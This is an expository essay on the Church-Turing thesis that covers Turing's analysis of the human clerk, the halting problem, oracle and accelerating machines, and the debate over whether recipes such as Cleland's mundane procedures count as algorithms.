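# The Church-Turing Thesis and the Brain: Algorithms, Recipes and Computing Power

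## What the Church-Turing thesis says

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following exact instructions with pencil and paper. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited paper tape. The English mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) as a model of a person calculating. The American logician Alonzo Church had published an equivalent claim a few months earlier, using a different formalism. Computer scientists rely on the thesis whenever they conclude that no step-by-step method can solve a problem because no Turing machine can.

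Some writers on the mind have used the Church-Turing thesis to argue that a computer can do whatever the brain does. They reason that the brain is a mechanism and that, by the thesis, a computer can do whatever a mechanism can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives two examples. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain, and that given Church's thesis this "follows trivially". The philosopher Samuel Guttenplan wrote in 1994 that some Turing machine will mimic the brain so long as mathematics can describe how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Whether these conclusions follow depends on exactly what the thesis claims, and about whom.

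### Effective methods and Turing machines

The subject of the thesis is the *effective method*, which logicians also call a mechanical procedure. A method for reaching some result is effective if it meets four conditions:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of which takes finitely many symbols to express.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result after finitely many steps.
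3. A human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
4. Carrying it out takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Long multiplication is an effective method, and so is the truth-table test in elementary logic, which shows whether a formula built from simple statements and words like "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the facts. One writes a row for every combination of true and false among the simple statements and checks whether the formula is true in every row. Logicians usually state claims about effective methods in terms of functions, where a function is anything that assigns exactly one value to each argument. The truth-table test is an effective method for finding the values of the function that is 1 for formulas true in every row and 0 for the rest. In its technical sense, "algorithm" means an effective method for getting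 an output from an input, though the computer scientist Donald Knuth later gave the word his own definition.

Mathematicians had used effective methods for centuries without defining them exactly. They came to need an exact definition because of the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann in 1928 called the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted an effective method that would decide, for any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is provable. Anyone who found such a method could simply present it, but proving that none exists requires a claim about all possible methods, and the word "ingenuity" in the fourth condition is too vague for such a proof.

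Turing replaced the loose notion with a machine. Its tape is divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and whether it changes state. The table below defines a machine that checks whether a row of 1s has an even length. It starts on the leftmost 1 in the state "even", because it has passed zero 1s.

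| State | Scanned symbol | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 1 | 1 | right | odd |
| even | blank | Y | none | halt |
| odd | 1 | 1 | right | even |
| odd | blank | N | none | halt |

On the row 111, the machine scans the first 1, moves right and enters the state "odd". The second 1 sends it back to "even", and the third to "odd" again. The fourth square is blank, so the machine prints N and halts, after four steps. The same four lines would work for a row of a million 1s, which is how a finite table can determine the values of a function for infinitely many inputs. East Tennessee State University's *Turing Machine Basics* has a version for strings that mix 0s with the 1s; a 0 can leave the count unchanged.

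Such a table is a string of symbols, so one machine can work on the table of another. Turing's code for tables uses a handful of letters. D followed by some number of As names a state, and D followed by some number of Cs names a symbol, with D alone for a blank. The instruction "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" is written DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit gives 313325311. A whole machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever becomes a single number of 47 digits.

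Turing then wrote out the table of a *universal machine*. Its tape begins with the code of another machine, and it prints the same digits that machine would print. It keeps a running record, further along the tape, of the other machine's tape, state and position. At each step it searches the code for the instruction that matches the current state and symbol, writes a new record with the changes that instruction requires, and prints any digit the other machine would have printed. One fixed table can therefore compute whatever any other table can, given the right code. The code serves as a program, and almost every modern computer likewise holds instructions and data in one memory.

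### Turing's analysis of the human clerk

In Turing's paper, the word "computer" means a person. Before electronic machines existed, computing was a job, and many thousands of people did it in business, government and research. Turing still used the word this way in 1947, when he predicted that the ACE, an electronic computer he had designed, would "do the work of about 10,000 computers". He argues for the thesis by examining what a human computer can do when working by rote.

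Turing imagines the clerk writing on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, but soon replaces the page with a one-dimensional tape, arguing that calculation never needs the second dimension. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, since in an infinite stock some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount of ink and nobody could tell them apart. This hardly restricts the clerk, because a sequence of symbols can always stand in for a new one, as the numeral 17 does. There is also a largest number of squares, B, that the clerk can take in at once. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them figure by figure. Likewise, there is a largest distance, L, from the squares in view to the next ones the clerk can look at without a search.

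What the clerk does next depends on the symbols in view and on what Turing calls his "state of mind". Turing assumes that only finitely many states of mind matter, for much the same reason as with symbols, because among infinitely many, some would be so close together that the clerk would confuse them. Instead of using a more complicated state of mind, the clerk can write more on the paper. Lastly, Turing splits the work into steps so simple that they are hard to imagine dividing further. In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol or shifts his view to nearby squares, and he may also change his state of mind.

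Together, these limits almost describe a Turing machine. If there are *n* states of mind and *k* possible contents for a square, counting the blank, the clerk can face at most *n* × *k*^B combinations of state of mind and visible symbols. That number may be huge, but it is finite, so a finite table can list what the clerk does in each. A machine with one state for each state of mind, which scans B squares and moves up to L squares at a time, goes through the same steps as the clerk. An ordinary Turing machine, which scans and moves one square at a time, can reproduce each of these larger steps as a series of small ones, using extra states to keep track of what it has scanned.

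Critics have questioned two of Turing's assumptions. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, ask how we can be certain that every elaborate arrangement of data on paper can be transferred to a one-dimensional tape without loss. Kurt Gödel, who generally accepted Turing's analysis, objected to the finite number of states of mind because the mind in use is "constantly developing". Turing had already offered a way to do without states of mind. Suppose the clerk stops after every step, forgets everything, and relies on a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine everything that follows. This seems a good answer for rote calculation, since a clerk who needed new kinds of thought along the way would be using insight and so would not be following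 an effective method. But it works by limiting the thesis to what a person can calculate by rote. Claims about everything that machines or physical systems can do (the physical versions of the thesis) came decades later and need separate support.

### Why logicians accept the thesis, and whether anyone can prove it

Every Turing-computable function has an effective method, because a person can follow any machine's table by hand, as with 111 above. The Church-Turing thesis is the converse claim that every function with an effective method is Turing-computable.

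Part of the evidence for the thesis is that every effectively calculable function anyone has examined has turned out to be Turing-computable, with no accepted counterexample in ninety years. Turing himself showed that his machines can produce the digits of π, of *e* and of every real algebraic number (a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Further evidence is that different formalisms agree. Church worked with the lambda calculus, which computes a function's values by repeated substitution in formulas, and with recursive functions, whose values follow from systems of equations. Emil Post and Andrei Markov proposed rules for rewriting strings of symbols. These systems look very different, yet mathematicians have proved that they all define exactly the functions that Turing machines compute.

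The value of this agreement as evidence is open to question. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all the definitions. Dershowitz and Gurevich point to the 1920s, when the *primitive recursive* functions seemed to logicians for a time to include every function that a person could calculate. These are roughly the functions that a program can compute when it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive. Turing's analysis of the clerk is still the best reason to believe the thesis. It is a different kind of evidence, because it starts from the clerk and not from a collection of examples. Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he seems to have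 accepted the thesis only once he knew of Turing's version.

Turing did not regard that analysis as a proof. He wrote that all arguments for the thesis are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and in 1954 he said of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". *Effective Procedures* (Salmon 2023) collects similar verdicts from Gödel, Church, Stephen Kleene and others. Their usual reason is that "effective" is an informal notion, and no mathematical proof can tie an informal notion to an exact one. This reason is weak as it stands because, as Elliott Mendelson pointed out in 1990, the easy direction of the thesis, from Turing machines to effective methods, involves the same informal notion, yet everyone accepts its proof. Salmon also proves, from the informal notion alone, that no effective procedure can decide which procedures are effective.

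Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that the thesis can be proved, building on a lesser-known argument in Turing's paper. Kripke considers a computation a special kind of deduction, in which the instructions are premises and each step follows from them. For example, "put 2 in the box, then add 3 to what is in the box" entails that the box ends up holding 5. He assumes that the steps of any mathematical argument can be expressed in the language of first-order logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows from premises in that language also has a formal proof from them. Turing had shown that a machine can generate all the formal proofs of first-order logic one after another. Such a machine will eventually generate the proof that contains the computation's result, so a Turing machine can obtain that result.

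Dershowitz and Gurevich instead start from four postulates about algorithms. First, an algorithm determines a sequence of states for each input. Second, each state is a mathematical structure in which the names of the objects don't matter. Third, a fixed, finite description governs each step from one state to the next. Fourth, only undeniably computable operations are available at the start. They prove from these postulates that every numerical function such an algorithm computes is recursive, and therefore Turing-computable.

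Only the premises of the theorems are in dispute. Someone who doubts the thesis can also doubt that first-order logic captures every calculation by rule, or that the four postulates fit every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to axiomatic proofs in general, arguing that the correctness of the axioms is a further unproved thesis, apparently of the same nature as the original. The objection looks correct, but the premises are plainer than the thesis, and a doubter now has to pick one of them to reject.

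### Functions that no Turing machine can compute

There are functions beyond the reach of every Turing machine, and a counting argument is enough to show it. Consider the functions that assign either 0 or 1 to each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every machine has a code number, so one can arrange in a list all the machines that compute a function of this kind. Call their functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define a new function g by

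g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n).

The function g differs from f₁ at the argument 1, from f₂ at the argument 2, and from every fₙ at the argument n, so it is not on the list and no machine computes it. The mathematician Georg Cantor had used the same diagonal method to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. Here it shows that there are more functions than machines, and that the computable functions are a vanishingly small part of all functions.

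Turing showed why the definition of g does not provide a way to calculate it. The apparent recipe is to find the nth machine on the list, run it on n, and switch the answer. But making the list requires first removing the machines that fail to give a value for some argument, and no general method can do this, because such a method would make g computable. Turing's own version is about whether a given digit-printing machine will go on printing new digits for ever. Answering that question can be as hard as solving a deep problem in mathematics. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the example of a program that prints one more digit for each pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two) it finds. Knowing whether it prints for ever would mean knowing whether there are infinitely many such pairs.

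The best-known uncomputable function is the halting function. Its value is 1 if a program p eventually stops when it runs on an input x, and 0 if p runs on for ever. The proof that no program computes it is short:

1. Suppose that some program H does compute it. Given any p and x, H always stops with the right answer.
2. Use H to build another program, q. The input to q is the code of a program p, and q first uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own code.
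3. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q halts at once. So q halts on p exactly when p does not halt on p.
4. Now run q on its own code. By step 3, with q in the place of p, q halts on q exactly when q does not halt on q.

This is a contradiction. Everything in q except H is easy to build, so H cannot exist. Given the Church-Turing thesis, the result also applies to people, so a clerk following an effective method cannot determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

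Textbooks commonly credit this proof to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu found that his 1936 paper does not even contain the word "halt", since Turing meant his machines to run for ever. He proved that no machine can decide whether any given machine will ever print a certain symbol. This is nearly the same problem, because one can treat printing a special symbol as the signal to stop. Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in his 1958 book. The printing problem was enough for Turing to show that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution. For each machine he constructed a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints the symbol 0, so a method for deciding provability would also have decided the printing problem.

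Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt, and a program that returns to an earlier configuration can be recognised as looping. The difficulty lies with programs that do neither, and even there the theorem rules out only a single method that works in every case. Turing remarked that people might, for all anyone knew, be able to calculate any given number of digits of his own uncomputable sequence, though they would need an essentially new method from time to time.

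### Two senses of computational power

One machine can be more powerful than another in two senses. It may compute functions that the other cannot, however long the other runs, or it may have more *computing resources*, meaning that it gets through more steps in a given time or has more memory. A person working through the table of a universal machine with pencil and unlimited paper can, in principle, compute every function that the fastest supercomputer can, but far more slowly.

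The Church-Turing thesis is about which functions can be computed at all. An effective method must finish after finitely many steps, but there is no limit on the number of steps or the length of a Turing machine's tape. A finite tape is enough if it can be extended as needed, because any computation that finishes uses only finitely many squares. In an illustration from Earlham College, a technician adds more squares whenever the scanner gets near the end.

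The truth-table test shows how much the two kinds of power can differ. A formula with *n* simple statements needs 2ⁿ rows. Ten statements need 1,024 rows, which a clerk could check in an afternoon. A hundred need about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about forty trillion years. The method is still effective, and the function is still Turing-computable. Turing applied the same distinction to real machines. In his 1945 design for the ACE, he wrote that it would solve only some of the problems that clerks can solve by fixed rules, and he specified which ones by the amount of paper and time a clerk would have.

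Claims about speed need a separate principle, which computer scientists call the *extended* Church-Turing thesis. In Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if any hardware device computes a function in time T(n) for inputs of size n, then a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)ᵏ, for some fixed k. This is a conjecture about the physical world, and quantum computers may refute it. Turing's analysis doesn't support it, because his clerk has unlimited time and paper.

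## Algorithms, recipes and non-algorithmic processes

Introductory computer science courses often explain algorithms by comparing them to recipes. A recipe is a list of instructions that a person can follow to a result, but no Turing machine can bake a cake. If recipes are literally algorithms, they seem to be counterexamples to the Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher Carol Cleland put forward an argument of this kind in 1993 and developed it over the next decade. Whether it works depends on what an algorithm is and what counts as carrying one out.

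### Knuth's five features of an algorithm

The word "algorithm" goes back to al-Khwārizmī, a Persian writer of textbooks who lived around the year 825. Its older form, "algorism", meant doing arithmetic with Arabic numerals. By 1950 people mostly used "algorithm" for Euclid's method of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both exactly. Donald Knuth tells this history at the start of *The Art of Computer Programming*, excerpted by InformIT, and then uses Euclid's method to explain the modern meaning. The method takes two positive whole numbers, *m* and *n*:

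1. Divide *m* by *n* and call the remainder *r*.
2. If *r* is 0, stop. The answer is *n*.
3. Otherwise replace *m* with *n*, replace *n* with *r*, and go back to step 1.

Knuth works through it with *m* = 119 and *n* = 544:

| Round | *m* | *n* | Remainder *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 544 | 119 |
| 2 | 544 | 119 | 68 |
| 3 | 119 | 68 | 51 |
| 4 | 68 | 51 | 17 |
| 5 | 51 | 17 | 0 |

The first round only swaps the two numbers, because 544 goes into 119 zero times. In the last round *n* is 17, so the greatest common divisor is 17. The method works because each round makes the numbers smaller, after a possible swap at the start, without changing their common divisors. Each division gives *m* = *qn* + *r*, where *q* is a whole number, so any number that divides both *m* and *n* also divides *r*, and any number that divides both *n* and *r* also divides *m*.

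According to Knuth, an algorithm is a finite set of rules with five further features:

1. *Finiteness.* It always stops after finitely many steps. Euclid's method does, because *r* is always less than *n*. So *n* shrinks from one round to the next, and a positive whole number cannot go on shrinking for ever.
2. *Definiteness.* Every step has one exact meaning in every case. "Divide *m* by *n*" has an agreed remainder when both are positive whole numbers, but people do not agree on the remainder of −8 divided by −π. Euclid's method is definite because *m* and *n* are positive whole numbers every time step 1 comes round.
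3. *Input.* It starts from zero or more quantities of a specified kind.
4. *Output.* It produces one or more quantities that stand in a specified relation to the inputs.
5. *Effectiveness.* Its operations are so basic that someone with pencil and paper could, in principle, do them exactly and in a finite time.

The fifth feature recalls Turing's clerk, and the whole list is close to the definition of an effective method. Knuth uses the term "computational method" for a procedure that has the other features but may run for ever. Euclid's own book contains one, a version of the same method that finds a common measure of two line segments. It never ends if they have none, as with the side and the diagonal of a square.

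Definiteness and effectiveness are easy to confuse. Knuth imagines an algorithm with the following step: if 4 is the largest whole number *n* for which *w*ⁿ + *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers, go to step 4. The step is definite, but he says it is not effective until someone constructs an algorithm to determine whether 4 is the largest such number. A non-effective step like this does not take us beyond Turing machines, though, because the question has a single yes-or-no answer. One trivial program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of the two is right. Anyone who cannot carry out the step doesn't know which program to use. The halting problem is different because it covers infinitely many programs, and no single program gives the right answer for all of them.

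Knuth also tests a recipe against his list. He says it presumably has finiteness, as well as input (eggs, flour) and output (a dinner), but it "notoriously lacks definiteness". For example, a dash of salt is less than an eighth of a teaspoon, but "Add a dash of salt" doesn't specify whether the salt goes on top or at the side. A trained chef can follow an instruction such as "toss lightly until mixture is crumbly", but an algorithm has to be exact enough for a computer to follow.

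He does not apply the fifth feature to the recipe, but a recipe lacks that too, because nobody can melt butter with pencil and paper. Better wording could remove the vagueness but could not make melting butter a pencil-and-paper operation, and Cleland's argument relies on this difference.

### Cleland's case for mundane procedures

Cleland calls recipes, directions and other everyday methods *mundane procedures*. Rapaport, in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a textbook, reconstructs her 1993 argument in eight steps, which come down to these:

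1. A procedure specifies something for people to follow, and this includes recipes as well as programs.
2. A mundane procedure is effective if following it always leads to a certain kind of outcome.
3. It is possible to describe the steps of a recipe precisely.
4. Whether a recipe for hollandaise sauce is effective depends on causal processes in the world. Where those processes were different, a cook could follow the same recipe and get no sauce.
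5. A Turing machine is an abstract object. It causes nothing, so it is equally effective in every possible world.
6. Therefore some effective procedures, such as the recipe for hollandaise, can do what no Turing machine can do.

The conclusion is true in a way, because an abstract object cannot make a sauce. But Cleland calls a procedure effective when it brings about an effect, whereas logicians call a method effective when a person can reach the result by rote, with pencil and paper. Rapaport suspects an unintentional pun on "effective". He also objects that an idealised person could not cook without equipment, so a failed sauce has no bearing on a thesis about what such a person can calculate.

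A computer connected to a robot arm could make the sauce. Cleland replies that the physical machine does have effects, but not because of anything that makes it a Turing machine. This is correct, and it shows how little the argument proves about computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar point against claims to go beyond Turing machines. By that reasoning, a Turing machine with a toaster attached would count as more powerful than one without, because Turing machines can't toast bread.

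To threaten the original thesis, Cleland needs a mundane procedure that yields the values of a function. She distinguishes three versions of the thesis. The original version is about functions of whole numbers, and she considers it open to question. A wider version is about all functions, including functions of real numbers, and she considers it false in at least some possible worlds. The widest is about all effective procedures, and she considers it clearly false because of the recipes. Her example for real numbers is an object that moves at a speed of one unit in a universe with Newton's laws. At each time *t* the object is *t* units from where it started, and Cleland suggests that one can see it as computing f(x) = x for every real number x. No Turing machine can do this, because most real numbers have no finite description to write on a tape.

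Horsten and Roelants replied to this in *The Church-Turing Thesis and Effective Mundane Procedures* (1995). They ask in what sense the moving object carries out an instruction. If it does, then an object at rest carries out the instruction "stay put", and it computes a function too. They also point out that nothing in the example determines which function the object computes, since measuring distance from a different starting point gives a different function. If any way of assigning numbers to times and places is allowed, the object computes every function, and the word "computes" becomes meaningless.

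Horsten and Roelants mainly object that Cleland is inconsistent. She insists that a physical machine is not a Turing machine, even when the two correspond part for part. But the moving object pairs times with places, which only correspond to numbers and are not numbers themselves. By her own standard, then, no physical process ever computes a function of numbers, even in an ordinary computer. The original thesis would be trivially true, because mundane procedures would compute no such functions. They conclude that Cleland has analysed a physical concept instead of Turing's mathematical one.

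Cleland's reply, *Effective Procedures and Computable Functions*, appeared in the same issue of the journal (recorded in Rapaport's reading list *What Is a Procedure?*, 2007). Cleland (2002), which unifies and extends her work on the subject, contains the materials for an answer. It distinguishes a procedure, which is a general type of course of action, from the particular actions of someone who carries it out, and both of these from the causal processes or interpretations that make those actions effective. On this account, the general procedure for hollandaise need not involve numbers, though particular physical actions can represent numbers under an interpretation, as a clerk's pencil marks can.

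This seems a reasonable defence of the moving object, but it does not help the argument from recipes. If a suitable interpretation is enough to connect physical events with mathematics, it also connects an ordinary computer with a Turing machine. The objection that Turing machines cannot operate in a kitchen is then much weaker. It is still unknown whether any physical process yields the values of an uncomputable function, and making hollandaise sauce is not evidence that one does.

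Cleland also reversed Knuth's complaint about recipes. In 2001 she argued that everyday procedures specify actions more precisely than Turing machine instructions do, and in the 2002 paper she called Turing machines only "procedure schemas". She has a point, since the instruction "print 1" leaves open whether to use ink or chalk, and even what a 1 looks like. But the omission does no harm in a calculation. Tuccini, Corti and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes, Beyond Computational Procedures*, point out that a clerk could put stones on the squares instead of writing, or swap two symbols throughout, and still get the intended result. A cook who consistently swaps two ingredients, however, gets a different dish.

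### Recipes as unfinished specifications

Cleland assumes that one can describe a recipe precisely, but the philosopher Beth Preston emphasizes how much real recipes leave open. In Rapaport's account of her 2013 book, recipes offer alternatives ("either sour cream or yogurt") and optional ingredients ("chopped nuts if desired"), and call for frosting without naming a kind. They often give no order for adding "the rest" of the ingredients, and omit obvious steps such as putting the cookies on a baking sheet. Cooks fill in these gaps and also change the instructions, for example by using walnuts in a pecan pie. Preston compares cooks to jazz musicians, and concludes that a recipe is not the complete plan that an algorithm is supposed to be.

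Rapaport replies that programs can be open in many of the same ways. He gives a program for the absolute value of a number, which is the number without its minus sign:

- if x ≥ 0, return x;
- if x ≤ 0, return −x.

When x is 0, both lines apply. The program doesn't specify which one the computer should use, but the answer is 0 either way. Similarly, "coat in powdered sugar" resembles a call to a subroutine, a smaller program stored elsewhere that specifies whether to roll the cookies or shake them in a bag. But a program can't run unless someone has written the subroutine. Rapaport therefore suggests that a recipe is more like a *specification*, the description of a task from which a programmer develops an algorithm. The improvising that Preston describes would then be part of the programmer's work.

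In *Are Class Lectures Computable?*, a discussion with his students, Rapaport (2010) treats lesson plans the same way. A teacher with a plan still has to respond to questions, watch the time and pick up whatever chalk is in the room. He considers the plan a procedure but not an algorithm, and expects it to be Turing-computable once someone has filled in the details. A student suggested starting a recipe with calibration instructions for measuring local conditions and setting the later steps accordingly. Rapaport agreed, and compared this to improvising in advance.

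Filling in the details takes a lot of work, as Tuccini and colleagues show by comparing food factories with home kitchens. A factory recipe for Jaffa cakes specifies 86.59 parts of sugar to 100 parts of flour, with air injected into the batter at around 19 °C until its density is about 0.88 grams per cubic centimetre. Industrial robots make food from recipes like this every day, but they need sensors because the outcome depends on more than the instructions. The wrong air pressure in the room can spoil a batch even if the robot has done everything correctly. Timing also matters. A clerk can stop in the middle of a sum and finish it a month later, but if a robot pauses for half an hour between blending the ingredients and adding the air, the batter begins to separate.

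Tuccini and colleagues conclude that everyday recipes cannot become programs, because an uncontrolled kitchen would require too many sensors. In a home recipe for students, the cook fries bacon for three to four minutes, "until beginning to crisp". The time is only a rough guide, so the cook also relies on sight, smell and experience. Someone making pizza touches the dough to judge whether it has risen, and kneads it with a force that suits its softness. Tuccini and colleagues contrast this with the Moley robotic kitchen, a pair of robot hands that reproduces a human chef's recorded movements. It could follow a recipe as long as the utensils lay almost exactly where they had been for the chef.

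That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They describe how hard it was in 2020 to measure everything that matters in a kitchen, but that difficulty does not show that any decision in cooking is beyond a Turing machine. The real gap is that an instruction such as "until beginning to crisp" leaves the decision to the cook's brain. Whether a Turing machine could make the same judgement from the same sights and smells is a question about the brain, which the recipe doesn't settle either way.

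### A cake recipe made exact

Suppose a recipe for a sponge cake ends with the words "bake in a moderate oven until done". Two careful cooks can follow this instruction and take their cakes out ten minutes apart, and neither of them has made a mistake. So the instruction is not part of an algorithm. An exact version might look like this, with illustrative figures:

1. Put the tin in an oven at 180 °C and start the clock.
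2. Wait until the clock shows 25 minutes.
3. Push a thermometer into the middle of the cake and read it to the nearest degree.
4. If the reading is 97 or more, take the cake out and stop.
5. If the clock shows 40 minutes, take the cake out, write down "failed" and stop.
6. Otherwise wait one minute and go back to step 3.

Step 5 is there to make the procedure finite. Without it, a cook with a broken oven would keep reading the thermometer forever. Rapaport describes a hollandaise recipe with the same flaw. If the cook has to mix "until an emulsion is produced" and no emulsion forms, the mixing never ends.

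The decisions in this recipe are easy to separate from the baking. The cook reads the thermometer at most 16 times, once a minute from minute 25 to minute 40. If the thermometer shows whole degrees from 0 to 300, there are 301 possible readings, which makes 16 × 301 = 4,816 combinations of time and temperature. For each combination, the steps determine whether the cook takes the cake out, waits or gives up. A finite table can list all these decisions, so a Turing machine can compute the right one in every case.

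A clerk in another town could make every decision in the recipe with pencil and paper, while someone in the kitchen read out the clock and the thermometer over the telephone and did whatever the clerk said. To weigh the flour, the clerk would compare a reading with a target and ask for another spoonful if the reading was too low. To time a wait, the clerk would count minutes.

However, the clerk would not have a cake. The person in the kitchen would have to do the mixing, and the oven would supply the heat that makes the batter rise and set. Mixing and heating are not steps in a calculation, and the cake is not the value of a function the clerk has computed. One could define a function from descriptions of the batter and oven to descriptions of the finished cake, and then ask whether a Turing machine can compute it. But that question is about the physics of baking and does not depend on whether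 a recipe exists.

A recipe is not a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, because it is not an algorithm whose output is uncomputable. A vague recipe is not an algorithm. If the recipe is exact, a Turing machine can make all its decisions, and the part that no Turing machine can do is not computation.

Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, uses a failed recipe to distinguish a narrow view of algorithms from a wide one. In his example, a cook on the Moon follows an exact recipe for hollandaise correctly but gets a mess, because the mixture does not form an emulsion there. On the narrow view, an algorithm has the form "do P", and the cook has carried it out perfectly. On the wide view, it has the form "to achieve G, do P", and the recipe does not work on the Moon.

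The same thing can happen in arithmetic. In an example by the philosopher Michael Rescorla, which Rapaport discusses, a computer runs Euclid's method on the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5, which is correct in base ten. In base thirteen, 115 stands for 187 and 20 stands for 26, and their greatest common divisor is 1, so the same physical steps would give users of base thirteen the wrong answer. The machine's success depends on how people read the numerals, which is not part of its instructions. This does not show that Turing machines cannot compute greatest common divisors, and the recipe's failure on the Moon is no better evidence that hollandaise is beyond them.

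Cleland is right that "effective procedure" has an ordinary sense, which Turing did not analyse, in which the point is to make something happen. A Turing machine could make the decisions involved in making a sauce, but this does not make sauce-making Turing-computable, because the cooking still has to be done. She is also right that Turing's analysis of the clerk does not settle what physical processes can do. She holds that her account makes better sense than the usual one of the physical possibilities for *hypercomputers*, hypothetical machines that yield the values of functions no Turing machine can compute. But supporting that claim requires describing a procedure that produces such values, and a recipe produces food rather than the values of a function.

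### Oracle machines and accelerating machines

The following procedure would produce such values:

1. Take a number *n*.
2. Ask whether Turing machine number *n*, started on a blank tape, ever halts.
3. If the answer is yes, print 1. If it is no, print 0.

This procedure has four of Knuth's five features. It ends after three steps, each step has an exact meaning, and it has an input and an output. It lacks the fifth, effectiveness, because the halting proof shows that no method can answer the question in step 2 for every *n*. Someone who had the answers could do the rest with pencil and paper, and would obtain the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute.

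Turing described machines with a step of this kind in 1939. He called the source of the answers an *oracle* and said nothing about its nature except that it could not be a machine. Tuccini and colleagues quote the logician Robert Soare's modern definition, in which an oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine with a second tape that it can read but not change. For every number, the second tape records whether that number is in a set A. If A is the set of even numbers, the tape adds no computing power, since the machine could work out every entry without it. If A is the set of numbers assigned to machines that halt, the machine can look up the values of the halting function.

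What an oracle machine can compute therefore depends on what is on its second tape. The mathematician Martin Davis objects to hypercomputation in general on this ground. In Rapaport's summary, Davis argues that every example produces uncomputable output only because it allows uncomputable input. This is a sound objection to the idea that oracle machines reveal a new way of computing, but mathematicians also use them to find out which problems would become solvable if some other problem were solved. Even machines with an oracle for the halting problem have limits. Repeating the halting proof for these machines shows that none of them can determine, for every machine of the same kind, whether it halts.

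Tuccini and colleagues propose to treat a cooking robot's sensors as oracles, because Turing's original machines cannot take in new information while they run. This is a harmless way to describe a robot, but it can give the false impression that a thermometer makes the robot more powerful than a Turing machine. At any moment the robot has received only finitely many readings, and an ordinary Turing machine with those readings written on its tape would make the same decisions. A sensor provides information about the kitchen, so it would help with an uncomputable function only if the temperatures there somehow encoded one.

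Whether the three-step procedure counts as an algorithm depends on whether the definition includes effectiveness. Knuth also gives a more abstract definition, with a set of states and a rule that leads from each state to the next. He notes that this definition leaves effectiveness out, so the rule may involve operations "that mere mortals cannot always perform". Oracle machines fit this definition, but they are not a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis because they do not fit the definition of an effective method.

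The accelerating Turing machine has no oracle. It has an ordinary table of instructions, and every step is one that a clerk could take, but each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes one second, the total time for infinitely many steps is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds.

To find out whether machine *n* halts, one gives the accelerating machine a table that makes it print 0 on a reserved square, imitate machine *n* step by step, and change the 0 to a 1 if machine *n* halts. After two seconds, the square contains a 1 if machine *n* halts. If it still contains a 0, the accelerating machine has gone through infinitely many steps without finding a halt, so machine *n* runs forever.

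An ordinary Turing machine with the same table as the accelerating machine would print the same marks in the same order. But while the square showed 0, an observer couldn't be sure it would stay 0. When the answer is 0, the accelerating machine has no last step at which it reaches that answer. It therefore fails the condition of finiteness, whereas the oracle machine fails the condition of effectiveness.

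Bertrand Russell wrote in 1936 that an example similar to this machine was only "medically" impossible, not logically so. Physics is also an obstacle to building one. If the first step took one second, the 144th would take less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds, roughly the Planck time, a scale on which present theories of space and time break down. Aaronson argues that a computer that fast would need so much energy that it would collapse into a black hole.

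Rapaport answers that an unlimited tape is physically impossible too, so anyone who accepts Turing machines as abstract objects should also accept accelerating machines. This is a fair point about abstract objects. But a Turing machine needs only a finite piece of tape for any single result, while the accelerating machine has to complete infinitely many steps for every 0 on its reserved square.

### Four senses of "non-algorithmic"

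If someone says that a process is non-algorithmic, for example that thinking is, the claim could mean any of four things:

1. *The instructions are too vague.* A recipe that ends with "bake until done" is non-algorithmic in this sense.
2. *The process follows no instructions.* A planet moves as gravity makes it move, without consulting a list of steps.
3. *The process is random.* No rule determines what happens next from what has happened so far.
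4. *The process yields the values of a function that has no algorithm.* The oracle machine for the halting problem would do this.

Only the last meaning rules out computation by definition. The table applies all four to examples.

| Process | Sense in which it is non-algorithmic | Can a Turing machine compute the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| "Bake until done" | Too vague | The question has no definite meaning until someone makes the instruction exact |
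| The decisions in the exact baking steps | None | Yes |
| A planet on an elliptical orbit | Follows no instructions | Yes, its position to any stated accuracy |
| A hundred tosses of a coin | Random | Yes, as with any finite list, though nobody can predict it |
| An endless series of random tosses | Random | Almost certainly not |
| An oracle machine or accelerating machine applied to the halting problem | Yields a function that has no algorithm | No |

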